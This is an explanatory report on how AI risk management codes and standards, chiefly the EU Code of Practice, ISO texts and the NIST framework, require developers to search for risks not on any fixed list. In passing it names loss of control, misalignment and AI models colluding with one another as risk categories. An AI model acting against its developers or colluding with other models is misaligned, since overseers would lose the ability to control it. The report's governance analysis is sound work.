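# Duties to search for unlisted risks in AI risk management codes and standards

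## What it means to identify a risk that is on no list

A duty to search for unlisted risks requires the developer of an AI system to look for serious dangers that the applicable rules do not name. Such duties mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the systems that companies build on them. Most safety rules for these models name a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and require developers to test for each one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. It names four risks that every signatory must assess and also asks signatories to look for others. International risk management standards and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ask for something similar in more general terms.

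A listed risk is one that a code, a standard or a company's own policy names in advance and requires the developer to assess. An unlisted risk is one that the relevant list leaves out, even if others have written about it. The same risk can therefore be listed for one company and unlisted for another.

### The vocabulary of risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, maintains ISO 31073, a common vocabulary for risk management in all industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces the text unchanged. This section uses five of its terms, with an AI model that is very good at finding security flaws in software as the example.

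| Term | Meaning in the ISO vocabulary | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of potential harm | The model's skill at finding flaws that an attacker could exploit |
| Risk source | Anything that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk | That skill, but also open access to the model, and hospitals that install security fixes late |
| Event | An occurrence, or a change in circumstances | A criminal group uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's records system, and breaks in |
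| Consequence | The outcome of an event, as it affects objectives | The hospital cancels operations and patients come to harm |
| Risk | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | Patients' safety now depends on something uncertain: whether such a break-in will happen, and how bad it would be |

Hazards are one kind of risk source. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reserves the word for things with an inherent capacity to do harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Other risk sources, such as late security fixes, poor data or confusion about who in a company may decide what, are harmless in themselves. Late security fixes, for example, injure nobody until an attacker takes advantage of them. A developer who examines only what a model can do will find hazards but may miss the other sources. Ziosi and colleagues see this pattern in many companies'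 policies, which concentrate on model capabilities and pay less systematic attention to how people get access to a model and where they use it.

ISO's definition of risk is broader than the everyday one because it covers good effects on objectives as well as bad ones. ISO's separate guide for safety standards defines risk more narrowly, as the probability and severity of harm. Rules on AI safety are about harm, so the narrower definition fits them better.

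### Why a missed risk stays missed

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the ISO 31000 guideline, divides the work into steps. Identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. Analysis establishes how likely and how severe they are. Evaluation compares the result with the organisation's own criteria, and treatment changes the risk, for instance by removing its source or making the event less likely. The NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, a guide for public agencies in New South Wales, Australia, phrases the steps before treatment as questions. What can happen, and why? What are the consequences, and how likely are they? Is that acceptable?

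In the hospital example, the developer first writes down that criminals might use the model to break into hospital computer systems. It then estimates how much easier the model would make such an attack and how many patients an attack could hurt. If the risk exceeds the level the developer has decided to tolerate, it might restrict the model to vetted security researchers. Each step depends on the one before, so if nobody writes down the hospital scenario, nobody will estimate its likelihood or have a reason to design a safeguard against it.

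A safeguard against one danger sometimes works against another that nobody identified. For example, a company that monitors accounts for hacking may discover a fraud it never thought of. The book chapter *Risk Identification* therefore slightly overstates the point when it says that "risks that are not identified will not be managed." Risks can also be identified later. ISO treats risk management as iterative, since risks "emerge, change or disappear" as circumstances change, and monitoring can send a developer back to the first step. But a developer that discovers a risk only after release could not have considered it when deciding to release.

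The ISO vocabulary defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment, and adds in a note that it can contain unidentified risk. A developer that declares a model's residual risk acceptable has therefore judged only the part it identified.

According to the same chapter, identifying as many risks as possible can also be a mistake, because the skill lies in choosing the right ones and describing them at a level of detail useful for analysis. People can use a general-purpose model for almost any task, so the harms they could imagine are endless. A workable duty to search must therefore require less than a complete list.

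### How company safety frameworks work

For most developers, the list that matters day to day is the one in their own safety framework, which sets out how the company identifies, assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve frameworks. A typical framework names a few domains of harm, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each domain, the company works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and uses this to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would become dangerous without extra protection. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain such thresholds. The company then tests its models against them. If a model crosses a threshold, the company tightens security or restricts the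 model's use, and in some frameworks it commits to halt deployment if it cannot put these protections in place.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) illustrates how an assessment can miss an unlisted risk. It covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a joint domain for automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google deems its risk acceptable, reasoning that the model should lack the abilities that a severe scenario requires. This inference is sound for the scenarios that Google has worked out, but the tests do not address others. Google undertakes to keep assessing whether further domains exist, and it has other safety practices outside the framework. Still, a severe risk from a fifth domain would change the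 verdict only once Google had noticed it and added it.

### Three ways to be missing from a list

People who call a risk "new" or "unlisted" can mean different things. The simplest case is a new domain of harm. Google's framework had no threshold for harmful manipulation until version 3.0, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, announced that version in September 2025. Before then, a Google model could have been extremely good at changing people's beliefs without crossing any threshold. In METR's survey three months later, only Google and the chip maker NVIDIA named manipulation or persuasion among the dangers their frameworks cover.

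A list can also name the right domain and miss a route to harm within it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of long context, the ability of newer models to read very large amounts of text at once. Developers had thought that biological risk depended on what a model learns in training, but with a long context, a user can give the model the relevant literature to work from. A developer who had kept dangerous biology out of the training data and tested what the model knew unaided would have found nothing wrong. Whether such a route counts as unlisted depends on how specific the list is. An entry for "biological weapons" covers it, but the tests follow a list of specific scenarios, which does not.

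A known risk can also grow, even if the model itself stays the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers may find new methods, or that someone may build better "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. If the risk is already on the list, its growth calls for analysis rather than a search. The difficulty arises when a developer judged a risk too small to list and never reassessed it. Lists can exclude risks because of their size as well as their subject. In April 2026 Google added a second, lower tier of thresholds in some domains, to capture significant risks that appear before a model reaches the critical level. ISO includes changes in context and signs of emerging risks among the factors to consider during identification, so there is good support for treating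 a once-dismissed risk as part of the search.

Different kinds of unlisted risk have to be found in different ways. To find a new route to a biological weapon, a developer needs biologists who will try out the model's new features. Those biologists are unlikely to discover a new risk domain unrelated to biology. To find a dismissed risk that has since grown, a developer only needs someone to review the earlier assessment.

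### How knowable a risk is

The absence of a risk from every list does not show how hard it was to find, because many unlisted risks are already known to somebody. Campos and colleagues use the phrase "unknown risks" for what an open-ended search should turn up, which makes it easy to mistake unlisted risks for unknown or even unknowable ones.

Some of the risks a developer misses have already been described by others, and the developer can find these by reading. Campos and colleagues want developers to begin with the published literature and catalogues, to leave out a known risk only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and to record the reasons. Other risks are in no publication, but a competent team with time and access to the model could discover them. The long-context route was presumably one of these until somebody thought of it.

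Risks beyond present knowledge are the extreme case. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes frontier AI as a technology whose major risks may be difficult to anticipate fully. One reason, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that developers assess models early in their life, while many harms appear only after other companies have built the models into products and large numbers of people use them. If a harm depends on products nobody has yet designed, more effort to find it before release may achieve very little, and the developer can only watch for it afterwards.

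These degrees depend on the person and the date. After Campos and colleagues published the long-context example, any developer could read about it, so failing to consider it became harder to excuse. How much a duty can fairly require at each degree depends partly on the legal question of what a developer could have foreseen.

### Some hard cases

Suppose that very many people come to depend emotionally on chatbots, and that some withdraw from other people or cope badly when a company alters or retires the product. None of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey lists this among the dangers it covers. It doesn't fit Google's definition of harmful manipulation, which covers misuse of a model with high manipulative capabilities, because emotional reliance requires neither misuse nor unusual powers of persuasion. It can arise when a friendly manner, constant availability and a lonely user combine,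 though each is harmless alone. The harm may also build up without any single dramatic event, and the ISO vocabulary allows for such cumulative consequences. The risk is therefore best understood as a new domain. However, for a company that had noted the effect years earlier, when few people used its product, and had set it aside as minor, it would be a known risk that has grown.

A developer could identify this risk with present knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues list published taxonomies of harm on chatbots and on mental health, so a developer who read the literature would at least be looking in the right place. To identify the risk, the developer has to describe it well enough for somebody to analyse, but does not have to prove first that it is severe.

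AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, raise a different difficulty. Several companies' purchasing agents, each of which passed its own tests, could react to one another's orders and exhaust the market supply of a medicine. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most assessments examine models in isolation and that tests with many interacting agents are underdeveloped. The general risk is therefore already in print, but nobody would know about this particular failure until they ran those agents together or it happened. A developer could truthfully claim to have "identified" the risk of agents interacting badly while knowing nothing that it could act on. Under ISO's definition, identification involves the sources of a risk, the events, their causes and their potential consequences, so a one-line entry is not enough.

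A gradual rise in danger across the whole industry is the weakest example of an "unlisted" risk. Several developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk from what is already available. Google, for example, regards the added risk from its own model as probably low if other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected. If every company reasons this way, each release can look harmless while the total risk rises. Ziosi and colleagues, citing earlier work, compare this pattern to the boiling frog. Every company may already list the risk domain, but the chosen baseline hides the growth in risk. Searching for new domains would not close this gap in the analysis.

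### Testing for a named risk and searching for an unnamed one

A test begins with a description of the harm. The developer knows which ability would be dangerous, designs tasks that require it, and decides in advance what result would cause concern. Google's "early warning evaluations" follow this pattern by testing the specific scenarios that the company has already worked out. If the test is fair and the model fails the tasks, the developer has some reason to believe that the model lacks the ability.

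A search for unlisted risks starts without a description of the risk. In the open-ended red teaming that Campos and colleagues recommend, testers probe a model for dangers without confining themselves to predefined categories. They cannot set a pass mark because they do not know what they are measuring, and the work has no natural end point. A successful search produces a description of a risk, which the developer can then analyse and, if it is serious, turn into a named risk with its own test. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret than a good test score, because there may have been nothing to find, or the testers may have been too few, too alike or too short of time.

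Developers have so far committed far more readily to running tests than to searching for unlisted risks. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Part of the reason may be that a rule-maker can specify a test, and an outsider can check whether the developer ran it. With a search, the rule-maker and the outsider have to judge the quality of the effort, because a careful search and a careless one can both find nothing.

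## What the EU Code of Practice requires developers to look for

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risks by three features rather than by a closed list. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its impact can also spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products.

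Article 55(1) requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks they may pose. This duty covers any risk that meets the definition of systemic risk, whether or not a regulator has identified it.

Article 55(2) of the AI Act (reproduced on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit) lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The article attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, and under the Code's objectives, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that followed every step of the Code's search and still missed a systemic risk therefore could not treat the Code as a complete defence. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) goes a little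 too far in describing adherence to the Code as creating a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### The search and the four fixed risks

Commitment 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the procedure for identifying risks. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to draft the Safety and Security chapter. One of the vice-chairs was Marta Ziosi, lead author of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

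Measure 2.1 requires signatories to compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which of them are systemic risks of this model. Signatories must also add four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), but they don't have to analyse whether these qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues call these four a "mandatory floor". The words "Signatories will identify" apply to both requirements, so a developer that assesses only the four specified risks has not met its commitment. It must carry out the whole identification procedure at least before it puts a model on the market. The Code relaxes some requirements for a model that is no more dangerous than an older one, but only after the developer has completed identification.

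The search starts from Appendix 1.1, which lists five types of risk that together cover almost any serious harm: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their list, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and intimate images made without consent. A signatory has to consider these examples but may decide that none is systemic for its model. They are a starting list and do not limit the search.

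The signatory must also take several kinds of information into account:

- research and data that are not tied to any one model
- what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including from monitoring, serious incidents and near misses
- relevant information from the AI Office (the Commission's regulator for these models), from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, or from bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes

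A developer is therefore supposed to learn from its competitors' accidents as well as its own.

In Recital (g), on the precautionary principle, signatories recognise that identifying risks should involve extrapolating from current adoption rates and from the direction of research. The recital gives particular weight to risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data. A developer should therefore consider how many people may be using a model next year, and thin evidence alone is a poor reason for excluding a possible risk. However, recitals guide interpretation of the commitments and do not create separate ones.

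### What makes a candidate systemic

Developers use the characteristics in Appendix 1.2 to decide which risks are systemic. Three are "essential" and repeat Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can propagate at scale across the value chain. Six more are "contributing": the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm. On the natural reading, a systemic risk must have all three essential characteristics but need not have any of the contributing ones.

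Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk and describes the list as non-exhaustive. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning or automating AI research. Ten are propensities, or behavioral tendencies, such as discriminatory bias or collusion with other AI models. The other thirteen concern the circumstances in which people use the model, including the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the social environment. A developer who worked through all 37 would consider much more than the model's capabilities, which are all that many company policies cover.

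Appendix 1.4 defines the four specified risks, and some definitions are broader or narrower than their labels suggest. CBRN covers accidents as well as attacks, while cyber offence covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A risk outside these definitions can enter the assessment only through the search for unlisted risks.

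### One candidate from start to finish

Emotional reliance on chatbots is a useful example because it is unclear whether the Code covers it. It does not fit the definition of harmful manipulation, since people can become reliant without anyone targeting them. But Appendix 1.1 lists public mental health as an example, so a signatory should at least consider risks similar to emotional reliance. Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a natural voice and a long memory of earlier conversations, and expects hundreds of millions of people to use it.

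| Step | What the developer decides | How the candidate could drop out or shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Compile candidates, Measure 2.1(1)(a) | Could emotional reliance stem from this model and be systemic? | Nobody raises it, or the team treats it as a problem for the companies that build companion apps |
| Analyse nature and sources, Measure 2.1(1)(b) | Does it have the three essential characteristics? | The team finds that weaker chatbots cause it too |
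| Identify systemic risks, Measure 2.1(1)(c) | Is it a systemic risk of this model? | The team classes it as an ordinary matter of product design |
| Write scenarios, Measure 2.2 | How many scenarios, and in how much detail? | The only scenario is vague or mild |
| Analyse the risk, Commitment 3 | How probable and how severe is the harm? | Tests last a few weeks, but the harm takes months to develop |
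| Decide on acceptance, Measure 4.1 | What level of risk is acceptable? | The developer chooses a lenient criterion |

The developer makes all these decisions. The AI Office receives a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code gives it no role in approving the list of candidates.

Some of the reasons for leaving out a risk are harder to justify than others. In Recital (b), signatories recognise that assessment should cover the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model, which undermines the argument about companion apps. Appendix 1.2 requires a significant impact on the "Union market" and doesn't mention public health, but Article 3(65) allows that impact to arise from harm to public health. The model's spread through other companies' apps would satisfy the requirement about the value chain.

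The word "specific" causes most of the difficulty. People became attached to chatbots that ran on much weaker models, so a developer could argue that this risk is not specific to frontier models and drop it. A statement by the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter, published with it and available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lends some support to this view. In it, they describe specificity to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition, and urge the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

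On a more generous reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if those capabilities make it materially worse. A lifelike voice and a memory that lasts for years might well do that here. This reading fits the rest of the chapter better. Weaker models could already help a hacker or write propaganda, but cyber offence and harmful manipulation are on the fixed list because advanced models could raise the danger significantly. Many of the examples in Appendix 1.1, such as intimate images made without consent, would also be odd to consider if a risk were ruled out whenever weaker models already caused the same harm.

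Still, a developer that took the narrow view would not be plainly wrong. Theodoros Karathanasis, whose paper is discussed in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, examines the ambiguity of terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" and asks whether developers will exploit it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues more broadly that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible category. Flexibility helps a duty to search, because a rigid definition would exclude some risks that nobody has yet imagined, but it also leaves the first interpretation to developers, who have the most to lose from a finding.

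If the developer does not rule out the candidate risk, it writes at least one scenario for it. One scenario might be that the company withdraws a popular voice after two years and many heavy users deteriorate. The developer then gathers general information about the risk. Measure 3.1 lists eight kinds of method for this, including literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels, and interviews or consultations with lay people. Next, the developer evaluates the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate may be as simple as "moderate".

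### Where the duty is weaker than it looks

The Code sets fewer requirements for the quality of the search than for the quality of the tests. Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation must each be "at least state-of-the-art", but Measure 2.1 contains no such phrase. It also sets no minimum number of candidate risks and does not specify who should take part or how long they should spend. By contrast, Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations and describes suitable qualifications for evaluators, though it ties their expertise to the particular risk under evaluation. The Code partly fills the gap in Measure 2.1 by requiring a signatory's safety framework to be state of the art and to describe its risk assessment processes, which include identification. A critic would still have to combine several provisions to show that a search was not thorough enough.

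Samwald and colleagues require open-ended testing in Measure 3.2, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Measure 3.2 is part of Commitment 3, whose five elements apply to "each identified systemic risk", and the stated purpose of the testing is to improve understanding of that risk. A developer that had identified only the four specified risks could therefore limit this testing to cyber offence and the other three, and never commission the unrestricted red teaming that Campos and colleagues recommend.

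Gardhouse and colleagues read the Code more generously, presenting open-ended evaluation as part of how developers identify systemic risks. Article 55(1) of the Act gives this reading some support, since it describes adversarial testing as a means of identifying systemic risks as well as mitigating them. The Code also provides that the elements of analysis may overlap and repeat. If a tester investigating cyber offence found something unrelated, Measure 2.1 would require the developer to take it into account as relevant information about the model. So the Code allows developers to add risks they discover during testing to the list of candidates, but it doesn't clearly require tests designed to discover such risks.

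Measure 3.1 has a similar ordering problem. The developer gathers general information "relevant to the systemic risk", but Measure 2.1 requires it to use that information when compiling candidates, before it has identified any systemic risk through the search. The sensible solution is to search the literature and incident records broadly at the beginning, then research each risk more narrowly. This sequence is not explicit in the text, so a developer could do only the narrower research.

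Measure 4.1 sets different rules for judging whether risks in the two groups are acceptable. For each specified risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, the developer may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are not suitable. This flexibility makes sense for a risk such as emotional reliance, which depends heavily on how many people use a product and how the company designs it, so a scale of model capabilities might measure the wrong thing.

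Under Measure 1.1, the safety framework must describe the safeguards that each tier would trigger and estimate when the developer's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Neither requirement applies to a risk that the exception leaves without tiers. The developer must still justify its criteria, allow a safety margin and hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable, but an outsider would find it harder to tell whether the model had exceeded the acceptable level of risk.

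There may also be little record of the candidate risks that a developer rejected. The Model Report must describe the search process and the systemic risks the developer identified, but Measure 7.3 does not expressly require the developer to list the candidates it rejected or give its reasons. The developer must keep track of "key decisions", which might include a decision to drop a risk, but the AI Office would see that record only if it asked.

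Outside tools can reproduce the same imbalance. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system that collects evidence about models for use under the Code. The system sorts 19 public benchmarks into four clusters, one for each specified risk. It uses the MIT Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, to connect benchmarks with harms, but every harm on the dashboard has to belong to one of the four clusters. This is a reasonable choice for a tool built from existing tests, but a regulator relying on the dashboard would not see evidence of any other risk.

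### How a missed risk can return

Signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including after release. They also commit to using lighter tests, post-release monitoring and information about incidents, and to widening or deepening the assessment according to what they find. If a developer has reason to believe its case for the model's acceptability no longer holds, it must update the Model Report and repeat the full procedure, beginning with risk identification. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed or the developer will release a more capable model within a month. It need not redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

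Incident reporting is the more promising way to find an unlisted risk, because harm triggers a report whether or not it falls in a named domain. Under Measure 9.3, a developer that learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in a person's death must report this within 10 days, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The developer must also investigate the causes "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment", and Measure 2.1 requires it to consider serious incidents and near misses when it next compiles candidate risks.

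In the chatbot example, the death of a user who had become dependent on the model could lead to emotional reliance being added to the list, even if the team had rejected it before release. But a slow decline in the social lives of millions of users might never produce a reportable incident. Monitoring could detect that decline, since the Code's suggested methods include user feedback and regular dialogue with affected groups. However, Measure 3.5 ties monitoring, like testing, to whether "the systemic risk" remains acceptable. A developer that followed the wording strictly would watch mainly for risks it already knew about.

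Recital (i) discourages that kind of reading. Signatories accept that they must read every part of the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, and that doing so is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. A developer that ran open-ended tests only within the four specified risks, or copied last year's candidates without looking again, would defeat the purpose of the search even if it complied with the wording of every provision. The recital gives the AI Office a good argument against such a developer, but it is less helpful when a candidate risk is disputed. Where Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories are to interpret it in good faith in light of the probability and severity of harm, which favours including a serious risk, and of Article 3(65), which makes inclusion depend again on the meaning of "specific".

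### How the drafts changed the list

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts of the Code to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version of 10 July 2025. The first draft named six compulsory risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the automation of AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, the list had shrunk to the four that remain today, because automated AI research had become part of loss of control and discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks for potential consideration.

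*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension in the negotiations over whether systemic risk should mean mainly the extreme dangers that AI safety researchers study, or should give equal weight to other risks. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Civil society groups made the same complaint. Their legal case was straightforward, because Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside public security.

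Industry mainly argued that the drafts required more than the Act did. Meta gave this and legal uncertainty as reasons for refusing to sign the final version. Companies won some concessions on other points. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), the third draft gave developers more freedom in how they met the Code's aims, removed key performance indicators and narrowed the requirements for outside evaluation. The drafters also had a legal reason for a short list. If systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models, it is doubtful that discrimination counts as one, because much simpler software can cause it. This reasoning is weakened by recital 110 of the Act, which Appendix 1.4 refers to and which mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

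The final text is a compromise. It keeps the four compulsory risks but requires every signatory to compile candidates from all five broad types and to draw on the examples. This brought discrimination back as a risk developers must consider, though they need not conclude that it is systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* remains critical, noting that the four specified risks make almost no reference to fundamental rights outside harmful manipulation. That criticism is fair to the fixed list, but whether it is fair to the whole Code depends on how seriously developers take the search, because the Code now leaves nearly all other risks to it. *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, observes that the final Code also cut detail about what risk frameworks should contain and relied more on general principles, so developers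 have less guidance on how to search.

### Who has signed, and what has changed since

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that part of the Code promotes AI safety, but that other parts harm innovation and the copyright rules are overreach (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI evidently did not object to the duty to search. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025), and the Commission's list includes no major Chinese developer.

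Fewer companies have to search than the 21 that signed. The chapter applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and many signatories are smaller firms without such a model. The drafters assumed that the obligations would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed 10^25 training operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Companies that have a model classed as posing systemic risk but refuse to sign are still bound by Article 55 and must show by other means that they comply.

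The chapter's text appears not to have changed. The drafters recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, but in August 2026 DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still dated the Code to 10 July 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in June 2026, postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems. The obligations for general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

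By early December 2026 the AI Office had published no known guidance on how to carry out Measure 2.1. The closest document is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, an October 2026 report on Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk. The report interprets the commitment through its wording, context and purpose, and recommends priorities for developers and a detailed checklist. A similar report on Commitment 2 could settle what "specific" means and whether open-ended testing has to look beyond risks the developer has already identified. The Scientific Panel could also offer advice, since signatories must take relevant information from it into account when they compile candidate risks. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific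 panel holds second regular meeting*.

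## How ISO standards and the NIST framework treat unforeseen risks

The EU Code applies only to companies that sign it, but any developer can follow the general risk management texts of ISO and NIST. These texts have no short list of compulsory risks, so an organisation that uses them has to identify all its risks itself, including the familiar ones. They are not necessarily more demanding than the Code, because nearly all of them are advisory, and some define risk in a way that lets the organisation decide how much weight to give harm to outsiders.

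ISO 31000 is the general risk management guideline for organisations of every kind. ISO/IEC 23894 (*Information technology*, 2023) adapts it to AI. (The IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's partner in electrical and computing standards.) ISO/TS 31050 (2023) adds guidance on emerging risks, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) advises people who write safety standards. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how a company manages its work on AI. The main American text is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF. A 2020 law called for the framework, and NIST describes it as a voluntary resource.

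| Text | What the organisation should find | Whose interests count | Force | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Uncertainties that could help or hinder its objectives | The organisation's, as it defines them | Guidance | Process and results, in a form the organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The same for AI, including emerging risks, uses and actors | The organisation's, with safety and fairness among the suggested objectives | Guidance | As in ISO 31000 |
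| ISO/TS 31050 | Risks that are new or poorly understood | The organisation's, especially its resilience | Guidance | A sample template for describing an emerging risk |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Hazards and reasonably foreseeable hazardous situations | Anyone who could come to harm | Guidance for writers of standards | Depends on the product standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risks to the organisation's AI objectives, and impacts on people and society | Both the organisation's and other people's | Requirements | Documents that an auditor can inspect |
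| NIST AI RMF | Existing, unanticipated and emergent risks | Individuals, organisations, society and the planet | Voluntary | Documented risks, including those nobody measures |

### What the ISO texts ask an organisation to look for

Under ISO 31000, an organisation should identify risks whether or not it controls their sources. It should consider, among other factors, the limits of its knowledge and the biases and assumptions of the people doing the work. Considering these two factors can help the team find unlisted risks it may have overlooked. ISO 31000 doesn't specify how long to search or how many people to involve.

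One of the eight principles in ISO 31000 is that risk management should be "dynamic", meaning that it should anticipate and detect changes as well as respond to them. For example, if a developer gives an existing model control of a web browser, the existing list of risks is out of date because the context has changed, even though the model is the same.

ISO/IEC 23894 brings this principle closer to an instruction by advising organisations to "establish organizational structures and measures to identify issues and opportunities" connected with emerging risks, trends, technologies, uses and actors. This could mean a standing team that reads incident reports and can reopen a risk assessment. A company that only vaguely expects everyone to notice new dangers would struggle to show that it had followed the advice.

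ISO/IEC say risk management should be dynamic because AI systems can change through continuous learning, customers' expectations can shift quickly, and legal requirements keep changing. The last two reasons concern the organisation's commercial and legal position. The principle that risk management should be "structured and comprehensive" matters a great deal to a search for unlisted risks, but the standard offers no AI-specific guidance on it.

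Annex B offers more practical help. It describes common sources of AI risk, including complex environments, lack of transparency, the level of automation, problems with machine learning, hardware faults, weaknesses in the system's life cycle and immature technology. The annex is "informative", ISO's label for supplementary material that sets no requirements. A team working on purchasing agents could start from "level of automation", ask what happens when no human reviews an order, and identify the medicine shortage described earlier. However, most of these sources concern whether a system works reliably. The Code's list also covers dangerous abilities and tendencies, which can cause harm precisely when a system works well.

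ISO/TS 31050 deals most directly with unforeseen risks. It characterises emerging risks as new and lacking sufficient data and verifiable information. Its examples include risks from previously unrecognised sources and from unrecognised changes in an organisation's context, and it lists exposure to "unforeseen hazards" among the possible consequences. The category therefore covers a new domain of harm, a new route to a known harm, or an old risk that has grown.

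Evidence about an emerging risk is scarce by definition, so the specification treats managing such risks mainly as a problem of acquiring knowledge. Its annexes give examples of changes in context that can create risks, and a template for recording an emerging risk. This approach suits AI better than one that starts with accident statistics. The specification also advises organisations to build their own resilience so that they can cope with events they failed to predict, but a developer might recover from an incident much faster than the people injured in it.

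### When risk means an effect on the organisation's objectives

Whether emotional reliance on chatbots counts as a threat depends on the definition of risk. ISO 31000 treats risk as an effect on objectives, which each organisation sets for itself. If a company's main aim is to increase daily use, lonely people who cannot put the product down help it succeed, so on a literal reading their reliance is an opportunity. It becomes a threat when it endangers something the company wants, for instance through lawsuits, bad publicity or a new law. The harm to users then counts only in proportion to the trouble it causes the company.

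This weakness affects unlisted risks more than familiar ones. Regulators, courts and journalists watch for well-known dangers, which gives companies a selfish reason to look for them. A harm that nobody has noticed, or that nobody can trace to a particular model, may hardly affect the company's objectives. A team that applied the definition strictly would have little reason to search for such a harm and might even prefer not to know about it.

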